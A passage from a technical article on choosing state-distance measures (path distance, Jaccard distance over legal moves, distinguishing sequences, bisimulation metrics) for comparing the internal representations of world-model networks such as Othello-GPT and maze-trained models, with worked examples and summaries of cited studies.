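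The one-step objective did worst, as expected from the theory. The objectives rank in the same order by correlation as by success rate, but with only four objectives this is weak evidence that one causes the other. Lawson and colleagues also point out that path distance ignores the robot's dynamics. A robot facing the wrong way may take longer to reach the next cell than one already facing it.

Neither study rules out the problem from the twelve-cell maze, where plain coordinates already correlate with path distance. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, dealt with it by comparing pairs of positions matched for physical distance. The environment, TwoRoom, has two rooms joined by a single door. The network, LeWorldModel, learns from images to predict its own next latent state, the list of activations it uses to represent an image. Matched positions in different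 rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as those in the same room. The ratio would be 1 if the latent space were just a scaled copy of the map.

This number comes from one saved copy of the network, before corrections to the training pipeline, and Singh did not repeat the measurement afterwards. Singh declines to draw conclusions about behaviour from it. In a related test, planning with one copy of the network had a success rate 39.1 percentage points higher for goals in the same room than for goals behind the wall. The gap fell to 12.7 points after a correction to the scale of the actions, and to −6.4 points with a different copy.

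Even a reliable ratio of 1.79 would not show that the network represents path distance. A network that stored the agent's coordinates plus a single "left room or right room" feature would also separate the rooms. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could compare cross-wall pairs near the door with equally spaced pairs far from it, like J–K and B–C in the small maze. The room feature would add the same amount to the dissimilarity of both pairs, while their path distances differ greatly.

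Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, measured path distance in TwoRoom with A*, a search algorithm that finds shortest paths faster than breadth-first search by estimating the distance that remains. Their model has two latent spaces, a low-level one for predicting the results of individual actions and a high-level one for predicting the results of several actions at once. Given a goal and two states, they checked whether the state closer to the goal by A* distance was also closer by latent distance, which would be true 50% of the time by chance.

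| Latent space | Nearest pairs | Farthest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level | 99.8% | 55.6% |
| High-level | 94.2% | 84.9% |

The original LeWorldModel scored 52.4% on the farthest pairs. A likely reason is that its training pushes the latent states towards a standard normal distribution. Zhao and colleagues calculate that two independent points drawn from such a distribution in 192 dimensions are about 19.6 apart, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. Once two states are far enough apart for their latents to be nearly unrelated, increasing the path between them hardly changes the latent distance. This can be true of a network that also separates the two rooms, as Singh found. (SCALE, another 2026 study, also compares latent distances with distances between task states.)

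A longer time scale was not enough by itself. When Zhao and colleagues concatenated three consecutive low-level latents instead of training an encoder to combine them, accuracy on the farthest pairs was 51.0%.

All of these networks learned one maze or type of maze from experience. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, gave small transformers a new maze in every input, written as a list of connections between cells. Distances between the embeddings of the cell names tracked city-block distance, but only at short range. The embeddings could not reflect the walls, because the network looks up each name before it has processed the rest of the input. In a later layer, one attention head (a component that draws information from elsewhere in the input) concentrated on cells one path step from the current position. A researcher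 who compared path distance only with the embeddings would have missed this.

A network can also contain the transition graph without spacing its activations by path length. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (*Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, 2024) gave a transformer a bottleneck that replaces each output with the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes. They counted how often one code followed another after each action and used the counts to build a graph of the environment, which an ordinary shortest-path program could search. The method requires the right codes to follow one another, but the codes for neighbouring places need not be similar.

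### Moves with no way back

In Othello, every move adds a disc and no move removes one, so if board y can be reached from board x, the number of moves between them equals the number of discs added, counting a forfeited turn as part of the move before it. Path distance therefore depends only on the difference in move number and on whether one board can lead to the other. A network that represented only the move number would match path distance perfectly on every pair with a finite distance.

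Few pairs of boards are connected by a sequence of legal moves. A set of 100 games with 60 positions each contains 6,000 boards and nearly 18 million pairs, of which 177,000, or about 1%, come from the same game. Some early positions can also lead to boards in other games. In nearly all the remaining pairs, neither board can be reached from the other, and this is always true of two different boards with the same number of discs.

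The simplest fix is to ignore the direction of the arrows, so that a route can undo moves as well as play them. Among the five boards at the start of the game, the starting board is then 1 move from each opening, and any two openings are 2 moves apart. Othello-GPT requires leaving out the starting board, and the six remaining entries are all 2, so no correlation can be computed. Hamming distance does vary across these pairs, with values of 2 and 4.

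Later in the game, sibling boards, which are each one move from the same parent, are still 2 apart, however different they look. If one move flips a single disc and the alternative flips ten others, the two boards differ on 13 squares but are still two steps apart. Boards can also be 2 apart because they share a child. The sequences d3, c3, c4 and c4, c3, d3 end on the same board, so the boards after d3, c3 and after c4, c3 are each one move from it.

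The researcher can also cap the distances by picking a limit c and replacing every larger distance, including the infinite ones, with c. Breadth-first search can then stop after c moves, which takes much less computation. Capping a metric gives another metric, but capping a one-way distance and then keeping the smaller of the two directions may not. With a cap of 10, the boards after d3 and c4 would be 10 apart although each is 1 from the start, which violates the triangle inequality. In the sample of 100 games, almost every entry would equal the cap, so the score would mostly reflect whether boards from the same game have similar activations. A cap makes more sense in a maze, where a network like LeWorldModel may stop distinguishing distances beyond some range.

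A third repair counts the moves from each of two boards back to their latest common ancestor. If the boards are p and q moves into the game and the ancestor is r moves in, the distance is p + q − 2r. It is always finite because every game starts from the same board. It is not a metric either, because it violates the triangle inequality. The boards after d3, c3 and after c4, c3 are each 1 from their shared child but 4 from each other.

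Finding the latest ancestor over all possible histories is difficult. Counting the opening moves that two recorded games share is easy, but using that count as r makes the distance depend on the histories as well as the states. For example, the two sequences that end on the same board after three moves would be 6 apart.

Recorded games also separate too early for this distance to vary much. Black has four first moves and White has three replies to each, so two random games share their first move with probability 1/4 and their first two with probability 1/12. Three quarters of the pairs of boards 20 moves into such games would be 40 moves apart, and a sixth would be 38 apart.

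A researcher could choose better boards by starting from one mid-game position and following several continuations for three moves. The resulting boards have the same number of discs and are 2, 4 or 6 moves apart by recorded history. Boards that separated recently also tend to have more discs in common, so the researcher would still need to check whether ancestry predicts the activations better than Hamming distance does.

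Random-walk distances need less adjustment. No Othello position can recur, so M(x, y) is the probability that random play from x ever reaches y, multiplied by a discount for the number of moves. Two routes lead from the start to the board after d3, c3, c4, each with probability 1/48, but only one leads to the board after d3, c3, b3. The first board therefore has twice the successor value, although both are three moves from the start. Comparing whole rows of M or of Pᵗ also gives finite distances between siblings, but this compares the boards' futures more than it counts the moves between them.

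### Routes between chess positions

Chess has more reversible moves. If both players bring out a knight, they can bring the knights back, so the starting position and the position after those two moves are 2 moves apart in either direction. But captures, pawn moves and the loss of a castling right can't be reversed.

Even reversible moves can give unequal distances in the two directions, because the players alternate. White reaches the position after Nf3 in one ply. To restore the start with White to move, Black must also move a piece out and back, so the return takes three plies. (This ignores the counters used to decide certain draws.) A researcher could use the smaller distance, the larger or their average, and the rules of chess give no reason to prefer one.

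On the shortest path between two positions, both players cooperate to reach the target. Finding such a path can still be hard. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for chess generalized to boards of any size, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a position can arise from a starting position, and also to decide whether any sequence of moves by both sides leads to a given player's checkmate. No known algorithm solves a PSPACE-complete problem in time polynomial in the size of the board.

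The routes between states may be extremely long. The diameter of a graph is the greatest shortest-path distance between any two of its states, and *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) cites a paper titled *The diameter of chess grows exponentially*. Deciding whether a short route exists can also be hard. *Losing at Checkers is Hard* (2018) reports that it is NP-complete to decide whether two cooperating checkers players can eliminate all the pieces of one colour within two moves.

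These theorems concern boards that grow without limit, so they do not directly apply to the ordinary eight-by-eight board, whose transition graph is finite. The practical obstacle on the ordinary board is the number of positions. White has 20 first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so a search from the start covers 400 positions after two plies. For close pairs, a researcher can keep the search manageable by working forwards from one position and backwards from the other until the two searches meet. For positions from unrelated games, a researcher will usually need to use a cap or an estimate.

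### Distances that points in space cannot match

Even when the researcher can compute every path distance exactly, activations may be unable to match those distances, because activations are points in Euclidean space and some graphs have distances that no set of points there can reproduce.

The smallest familiar example is a cycle of four states, such as the cells A, B, F and E in the maze. Neighbours are 1 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart. Since A and F are 2 apart and B is 1 from each, B must lie halfway between them. E must lie there too, so B and E end up 0 apart instead of 2, however many dimensions are used. The five Othello boards have the same problem if moves can be reversed, because the start would have to be the midpoint between every pair of openings.

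How much the score drops depends on how the researcher measures activation distance. If the four cells sit at the corners of a square with side 1, opposite corners are 1.41 apart in a straight line, while their path distance is 2. The correlation with path distance is still perfect because there are only two different values. In a cycle of six states, the path distances are 1, 2 and 3, while the straight-line distances in a regular hexagon with side 1 are 1, 1.73 and 2. A rank correlation is still perfect, but an ordinary correlation falls slightly below 1.

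Squaring the distances removes the discrepancy in the square, because the squared distances are 1 and 2. Squared distances also work for the Othello openings if the start is at the origin and the four openings lie one unit away in perpendicular directions. The measure 1 minus correlation behaves like a squared distance, because it equals half the squared distance between patterns that have been centred and scaled to length 1.

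For some graphs, no arrangement of points has squared distances equal to the move counts. Suppose two non-adjacent states share three neighbours, and no two of those neighbours are adjacent. The squared distances should be 1 between each of the two states and each shared neighbour, and 2 for all other pairs. The three neighbours then form a triangle with sides of 1.41. Two points at distance 1 from all three corners can have a squared distance of at most 4/3, but the two states need a squared distance of 2.

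Diffusion distance avoids this limitation. If each state x has the coordinates Pᵗ(x, z)/√π(z), one for every state z, the straight-line distances between these points are exactly the diffusion distances. A network with enough dimensions could therefore match the predicted diffusion distances perfectly, but even the best possible network may score below 1 against path distance.

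## Comparing the sets of legal moves

Path distance is infinite or constant for most pairs of Othello boards. A distance based on the moves available right now is always finite and takes little computation. If L(x) is the set of legal moves in state x, the Jaccard distance between two states is

d(x, y) = 1 − |L(x) ∩ L(y)| / |L(x) ∪ L(y)|,

where the vertical bars count the moves in a set. It is 0 if the two states have exactly the same legal moves and 1 if they have none in common. It obeys the triangle inequality, but it is only a pseudometric on states, because different states can have the same legal moves. If neither state has a legal move, the formula divides zero by zero, and the natural choice is to set the distance to 0.

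At the start of an Othello game, Black can play c4, d3, e6 or f5. White can then play c3, e3 or c5 after d3 or c4, and f4, d6 or f6 after f5 or e6. The distance is therefore 0 between the boards after d3 and c4, 0 between the boards after f5 and e6, and 1 for every other pair, including all pairs with the start. Hamming distance makes the same prediction for the four openings, so these four boards cannot distinguish the two measures.

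White's replies give boards with partly overlapping sets. These distances are again calculated from the rules.

| Pair of boards | Black's shared moves | Moves legal on either board | Jaccard | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After d3, c3 and after c4, c3 | e6, f5 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 |
| After d3, c3 and after d3, e3 | f5 | 8 | 0.88 | 4 |
| After d3, c3 and after d3, c5 | e6 | 8 | 0.88 | 4 |
| After d3, e3 and after d3, c5 | f6 | 9 | 0.89 | 4 |

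The first row also shows that boards with the same legal moves now can differ one move later.

On the five-position line, the agent can move both ways from positions 2, 3 and 4, so the distances between those positions are 0. Each end is 0.5 from the inner positions, and the two ends are 1 apart. These distances correlate at 0.67 with path distance over the ten pairs, although they don't distinguish the inner positions. The twelve-cell maze has a similar problem, because a cell's legal moves depend only on the walls around it. The top-left corners of the two rooms, A and C, allow the same moves and so are at distance 0, but the agent needs six moves to get between them.

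### Why training on moves might group boards this way

Li and colleagues trained the main version of Othello-GPT on games in which every legal move was equally likely. The best possible prediction therefore gives each legal move the same probability, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as learning to do this. Two boards with the same legal moves need the same output, so representing them differently does not help the network predict the next move.

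Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, work out what this pressure does to the activations from which a network computes its output. They assume that training can place these activations anywhere and that it continues until the prediction error reaches its minimum. Under these assumptions, the activations for two contexts with the same set of possible next symbols come to point in the same direction, even if the symbols have different probabilities. For contexts with different sets, they suggest an approximation based on the overlap. If A and B are two sets drawn from a vocabulary of V symbols, the inner product of their activations is roughly proportional to

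|A ∩ B| − |A||B| / V.

Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives a cosine similarity. With Othello-GPT's 60 symbols, it is 1 for the boards after d3 and c4 and −0.05 for the boards after d3 and f5. Both values nearly match the Jaccard prediction. For the boards after d3, c3 and after c4, c3, the cosine similarity is 0.46, while the Jaccard similarity is 0.33. A test of this theory should therefore use the theory's own formula for the predicted matrix.

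The overlaps matched the activations well in small transformers trained on simple children's stories. It is less certain that they would in Othello, because the theory defines the set for a context as the symbols that followed it in the training data. Most mid-game histories occur only once in 20 million random games, so only one move follows each of them, and the network has to learn the other legal moves by generalising from other games.

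Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested the idea on Othello square by square. They called an occupied square useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Linear probes on a six-layer transformer decoded the useful squares better at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. They then retrained the network and split each training update into a part from predicting the next move and parts from other predictions. The next-move part helped the network represent useful squares, but its effect on useless squares was indistinguishable from zero. The network still learned the useless squares from the other parts, though less well.

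Boards with the same legal moves should lie closer together in later layers but remain distinguishable. Two boards that differ only in one useless disc have a Jaccard distance of 0 between their sets of legal moves, but Rofin and colleagues' probes could still detect such discs better than chance.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for the same grouping in how trained networks generalise. Their method, the inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a network on a small invented task and checks which inputs it then treats alike.

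For each of 100 tasks, they assigned every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that different move sequences leading to the same state had the same label. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They then computed two scores. The score for respecting state is high if sequences that lead to the same state receive the same prediction. The score for distinguishing state is high if sequences that lead to different states receive the same prediction no more often than chance. Both scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always predicted 1 would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish any states.

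Vafa and colleagues listed all valid ten-move Othello openings, chose one board that many of them reach, and kept every valid ordering of moves that leads to it. This gave 210 openings, or 2,100 inputs counting the position after each move. Random games would make the test too easy, because two sequences from random games almost never reach the same board unless one is a reordering of the other. A network could then score well just by checking whether two sequences contain the same moves.

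The table gives the Othello scores for five types of network. The untrained networks started from random weights and received only the fine-tuning. The last two columns give the trained networks' distinguishing score separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves.

| Network | Respecting, untrained | Respecting, trained | Distinguishing, untrained | Distinguishing, trained | Same moves | Different moves |
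|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every trained network was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves than boards with different ones. Vafa and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the networks generalise by legal moves. On the line, where the agent could also legally stay in place at any position, the trained transformer scored 0.626 for pairs of inner positions and 0.710 for other pairs.

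Compared with the untrained baseline, training the transformer to predict Othello moves left its respecting score almost unchanged and lowered its distinguishing score by 0.22, to 0.624. This drop could mean that the network learned to group boards during training, but the split by legal moves has no untrained baseline. An untrained transformer might show the same gap between 0.458 and 0.625, because sequences that lead to boards with the same legal moves tend to look alike.

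The lower score also does not mean that training destroyed information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%.

The table also suggests that shared legal moves explain very little of the transformer's low distinguishing score. That score should be a weighted average of the last two columns. Since 0.624 is close to 0.625, pairs with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of the pairs of different boards. Even if the network had distinguished all of them, its score would have risen by less than 0.01. The method seems sound, because the same calculation for the line implies that inner pairs make up 39% of the total, and a long random walk with a "stay" move would give 40%. The network also gives the same prediction too often for boards with different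 legal moves, and some other kind of similarity must account for most of those errors.

Hamming distance could also explain the gap, because the openings that share legal moves differ on fewer squares than those that don't. If this pattern continues through the first ten moves, a network that generalised by Hamming distance would show a similar gap. A stronger test would compare pairs with the same number of differing squares, some with the same legal moves and some with different ones.

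Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board. The predicted board often had errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that the network represents useless squares less well. Neither study measured distances between activations, so neither gives an RSA score for Jaccard distance.

### Judging chess positions by their moves

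*Tracking World States with Language Models* uses legal moves to score chess positions that a language model has reconstructed from a list of moves. It rejects edit distance and the share of matching squares as measures. If the reconstructed board is missing only a king, the edit distance can be 1 and more than 98% of the squares match, but the position makes no sense as chess.

The study uses precision and recall of legal move sequences instead. It estimates precision by playing random four-move sequences from the reconstructed position, choosing uniformly among the legal moves at each step, and counting how often the whole sequence is also legal from the true position. Recall reverses the roles of the two positions.

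With sequences of one move, these measures come close to Jaccard distance. Precision p is then the share of the reconstructed position's legal moves that are legal in the true position, and recall r is the share of the true position's legal moves that are legal in the reconstructed one. If the positions share at least one move, the Jaccard distance is

d = 1 − 1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1).

Precision ignores legal moves that the reconstruction misses. If the reconstruction allows 10 of the true position's 30 legal moves and no illegal ones, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3. Jaccard distance combines precision and recall into one symmetric measure.

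The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 10,000 games from the website Lichess, cut to between 5 and 50 moves. Across all the games, precision and edit distance ranked the reconstructions similarly, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) of 0.69. As games got longer, the agreement weakened and average precision fell from about 0.6 to 0.015. Part of the overall agreement therefore seems to come from both measures getting worse with game length.

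### Probabilities, outputs and unlabelled moves

Jaccard distance counts every legal move equally. This suits random Othello games, but in chess most legal moves are ones that a competent player would hardly consider. A distance between probability distributions gives likely moves more weight. One choice is the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H(p, q)² = 1 − Σ √(p(m) q(m)),

where p(m) and q(m) are the probabilities of move m in the two states and the sum covers all moves. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) uses it as a measure of how much the meanings of symbols differ, in a theory of what prediction teaches a network. If each legal move is equally likely, the sum becomes |A ∩ B| / √(|A||B|), so the distance still depends only on the sets. It is 0.71 for the boards after d3, c3 and after c4, c3.

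In games between people, most middle-game positions occur too rarely to estimate move probabilities by counting what players did, so a researcher would need a separate model of human play. That model's errors would affect the predicted matrix, and the rules would no longer determine it. The theory of Zhao, Behnia and colleagues also implies that, after enough training, the set of possible moves affects the directions of the activations more than the probabilities do.

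A researcher can instead use the probabilities that the network gives to each move. For the main version of Othello-GPT, this should give nearly the same distances as the true legal moves. For the version trained on championship games, the distances would also reflect which moves strong players prefer. Because this matrix comes from the network's output rather than from the rules, it is better used as a control, to see how much of the activation matrix the output explains.

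Another variant ignores the names of the moves. The simplest version compares only the number of legal moves. White has three moves after each of the four Othello openings, so every distance between these positions is 0 and the correlation is undefined. A less drastic version rotates or reflects one board to find the best match between the two sets of moves, which also puts the four openings at distance 0. Neither version suits activations close to the output, because the network must predict particular squares.

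Even if chess moves keep their labels, the notation affects which moves two positions share. In standard notation, a knight's move to f3 is written "Nf3" whether it starts from g1 or e5, so two positions with a knight on different squares can share that move. Notation that includes the starting square gives the two moves different labels.

### Agreement near the output

A high score for Jaccard distance can be circular. Othello-GPT's training task is to predict legal moves, and it computes its predictions from its last activations. If those activations are similar for boards with the same legal moves, this may show only that the network does its training task.

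*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) breaks Othello-GPT's activations into simpler components. In the second to fifth layers, many of these components describe the contents of squares. In the sixth layer, some mark particular squares as legal moves and directly raise the network's scores for those squares. This suggests that the problem begins in the sixth layer, where a match with Jaccard distance is almost guaranteed. A match would be more informative in the middle layers, where the network still seems to be computing the state of the board.

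Even in the last layer, agreement doesn't have to be perfect. Othello-GPT converts 512 activations into 60 scores through a linear map, so at least 452 dimensions have no effect on the scores. The activations for boards with the same legal moves could differ greatly along those dimensions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) found something similar in networks trained on game moves. A board probe and the network's move predictor read the same activations but relied on almost orthogonal directions. When an attack made the network predict an illegal move, the probe often still decoded a board on which that move was illegal.

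A transformer can also benefit from keeping more information than it needs to predict the next move. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey et al., 2026) explains that the activations for each symbol help predict the next symbol and also store information that the network reads when it predicts later ones. Later positions do not read the output of the last layer, so information about the rest of the board is most likely to disappear there.

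Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) show the effect on distances in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer on a repeating pattern of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer who starts partway through must work out its position in the pattern. The observer can be in 36 possible states of belief about this, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit.

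Distances between these beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances within the network, compared with 31% for distances between next-bit probabilities. The comparison favours beliefs because Shai and colleagues first used regression to find the part of the activations that best matched the beliefs. They also had to combine activations from all the layers, since the last layer alone represented the beliefs poorly.

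For Othello, a researcher can check for circularity with pairs of boards that have the same legal moves. The Jaccard distance is 0 for each pair, and the network's outputs should be nearly identical. If the activation distances at some layer still increase with the number of differing squares, that layer represents more of the board than the next move requires.

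## Comparing what can happen next

The Jaccard distance between the boards after d3 and c4 is 0. If White then plays c3, Black can play b3 on the d3 board but not on the c4 board. A distance based on more than one move ahead will therefore be greater than 0 for these boards.

Automata theory has an exact version of this comparison. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences if and only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class, so for any two of its states, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues build on this theorem in their 2024 paper.

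This definition can merge positions that a player would distinguish. No move is legal on a full Othello board, so the definition treats all full boards as equivalent, regardless of who won.

### Shortest distinguishing sequences

A distinguishing sequence is a sequence of moves that is legal from one state and not from the other. If the shortest one for states x and y has n moves, the distance between them is

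d(x, y) = γⁿ⁻¹,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If no sequence distinguishes the states, the distance is 0. States with different legal moves are at distance 1, and each extra move of agreement multiplies the distance by γ.

Różowski (2024), in *A Complete Quantitative Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Regular Expressions*, uses n as the exponent because one automaton can accept the empty sequence while another rejects it. With γ = 1/2, the set of all strings of a's is at distance 1/4 from the set that contains only the empty string and "a", because "aa" is the shortest string in just one of them. It is at distance 1 from the empty set, which does not contain the empty string. In a game the empty sequence is always legal, so the exponent n − 1 sets the largest distance to 1.

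To find n, a researcher compares the legal moves on the two boards and, if they match, plays each move on both boards and compares again. *Up-To Techniques for Behavioural Metrics via Fibrations* (2018) expresses the distance for deterministic automata as a fixed point, a solution to an equation with the distance on both sides. For a game, d(x, y) is 1 if the legal moves differ, and otherwise γ times the largest distance between the two states reached by playing the same move from x and y. If one move could lead to several states, as in a nondeterministic automaton, computing the distance would be PSPACE-hard.

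Under the rules of Othello, the boards after d3 and c4 are at distance γ, as are the boards after f5 and e6. The other four pairs of openings are at distance 1. Hamming distance gives the same two groups, so the correlation with the invented activations is again 0.87.

On the five-position line, moving left is illegal only at position 1, and moving right only at position 5. The two ends are therefore at distance 1 from every other position and from each other. Moving left twice is illegal from 2 but legal from 3 and 4, and moving right twice is illegal from 4 but legal from 3, so every pair of inner positions is at distance γ. Over the ten pairs, the correlation with path distance is 0.44, compared with 0.67 for Jaccard distance. Looking further ahead separates the inner positions but, unlike Jaccard distance, doesn't distinguish pairs with one legal move in common from pairs with none.

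The distance between neighbours also depends on how far they are from an end. On a line of eleven positions, 1 and 2 are at distance 1, while 5 and 6 are at distance γ⁴ because five moves left are legal from 6 but not from 5, and no shorter sequence distinguishes them. In the twelve-cell maze, the corners A and C have a Jaccard distance of 0 and a path distance of 6. Their distance under this measure is γ² because "down, down, left" is legal from C but not from A, and no shorter sequence distinguishes them.

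Any sequence that distinguishes x from z also distinguishes a third state y from one of them, since it must be either legal or illegal from y. The distance from x to z therefore cannot exceed the larger of the distances from x to y and from y to z. A distance with this property is an ultrametric. Any finite set with an ultrametric can be represented by points in Euclidean space with exactly the same distances, which is not always true of path distance. We can construct these points by drawing the states as the leaves of a tree that branches where their futures diverge, giving each branch a direction perpendicular to all the others, and choosing lengths that produce the right squared distances.

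Most pairs of mid-game Othello boards differ in their legal moves, so this distance makes nearly every entry of the predicted matrix 1, whether the boards share nine moves out of ten or none. A researcher can keep more of the variation by taking the Jaccard distance between the two boards' sets of longer legal move sequences. After d3 there are 14 legal two-move sequences, four beginning with c3, five with e3 and five with c5. There are also 14 after c4. The two boards share all the sequences that begin with e3 or c5 and two of those that begin with c3, so they have 12 of the 16 distinct sequences in common and the distance is 0.25.

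Limiting the length of the sequences also limits the computation. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) develops a similar idea for agents with limited memory and horizon, and groups histories that no such agent could tell apart.

### Compression and distinction scores

Vafa and colleagues use distinguishing sequences to test what a network predicts, without looking at its activations. Testing only the next move is too weak, because in their Connect-4 variant with a thousand rows, a program that always gives each column probability 1/7 makes a valid next move in more than 99% of states. In one example from the paper, two boards have the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

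The paper defines the boundary between two states as the set of move sequences that are legal from one state but become illegal from the other only at the last move. A network's boundary between two histories depends on the moves it accepts. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1%.

They compute three scores:

- Compression precision uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A pair passes if the network accepts the same continuations after both.
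- Distinction precision uses histories that lead to different states. It is the share of the network's boundary that really distinguishes the states.
- Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the network also recognises.

The full boundaries are too large to list, so the researchers estimated them from 30 sampled continuations. For Othello, they simulated 1,000 random games. The compression test used boards that at least two games had reached, and the distinction tests compared different boards from the same point in the game. The researchers tested the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained.

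| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network may be better than its 0.00 suggests, because a pair fails if the network rejects even one move in any of the 30 continuations. Random games seldom reach the same board except in the first few moves, so a typical continuation is about 55 moves long and the 30 together contain about 1,650 moves. If the network wrongly rejected one move in a thousand, independently, it would fail about 80% of pairs. A network that imitates strong players also gives many legal but poor moves probabilities near 1%, and a small difference between two histories could push such a move's probability across the threshold.

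A separate test suggests that the threshold is only part of the problem. Vafa and colleagues let each network play, but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both networks produced only legal games. With a 10% chance of replacement at each move, 97% of the games from the network trained on random play were fully legal, compared with 5% for the championship network. The replacements lead to boards that rarely occur in championship play, so the championship network's result shows poor generalisation to unfamiliar boards more than a failure to merge equivalent histories.

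The length of the continuations also matters in practice. The same paper tests a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan's streets, written as turn-by-turn directions. Its compression precision was 100% when the researchers compared single next turns. With full continuations it was 50%, although its distinction scores were 0.99 and 1.00.

A researcher can use these scores to decide which network is worth testing with RSA. A network with a compression precision near zero produces different outputs for histories that lead to the same board, so its activations for those histories cannot all be the same. The scores are not themselves an RSA result, because two histories can produce the same continuations from quite different activations.

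### Rewards and next states

Distinguishing sequences record only when two futures first differ. Bisimulation metrics also measure by how much. They come from work on Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action in each state earns a numerical reward and leads to the next state with known probabilities. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, introduced such a metric for these processes. In the form that later papers use, it is

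d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ W(P(x, a), P(y, a)) ].

Here r(x, a) is the reward for action a in state x, P(x, a) gives the probabilities of the next states, and γ is the discount factor. W is the transport distance between the two sets of probabilities, where d itself measures how far probability moves from one state to another.

Suppose x leads to a win half the time and y three quarters of the time, with a loss otherwise. A win gives a reward of 1, a loss gives 0, and both end the game, so the win and loss states are at distance 1. To get from x's outcomes to y's, a quarter of the probability has to move from loss to win, so W is 0.25 and, with γ = 0.9, d(x, y) is 0.225.

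Because d appears on both sides, the researcher starts with every distance at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, prove that after n rounds the error is at most γⁿR/(1 − γ), where R is the largest difference in reward. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, 66 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01. (Their version of the metric also compares states from two different decision processes.)

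The five-position line can serve as an example again, but now the agent can push against either end and stay where it is. Pushing right at position 5 earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns nothing. Each move has only one possible result, so W is the distance between the two next states. With γ = 0.9, the distances between neighbours develop as follows.

| Round | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
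|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Pushing right separates 4 from 5 in the first round because only 5 gives a reward. In the next round, moving right from 3 and 4 leads to 4 and 5, so the distance between 3 and 4 becomes 0.9 × 1. The difference then spreads leftwards, shrinking by a tenth at each step, and the distances stop changing after four rounds.

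The bisimulation distance between positions further apart is the sum of the distances for the steps between them, so 1 and 5 are 3.439 apart. Over the ten pairs, the correlation between bisimulation distance and path distance is 0.99. Bisimulation distance is also related to value, which is the total discounted reward that an agent can collect from a state by acting as well as possible. The values on this line are 6.561, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. In general, the bisimulation distance between two states is at least as large as their difference in value, and on this line the two are equal. A network that stored only the value of each position would therefore match this prediction perfectly, and a network that stored the agent's position would match it nearly perfectly.

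### What counts as a reward in a board game

If no move on the line earned a reward, every distance would stay at 0. Ferns and colleagues give a similar example with four states that are all equivalent until one of them gives a reward. A metric of this kind needs a reward, or some other label, to distinguish states.

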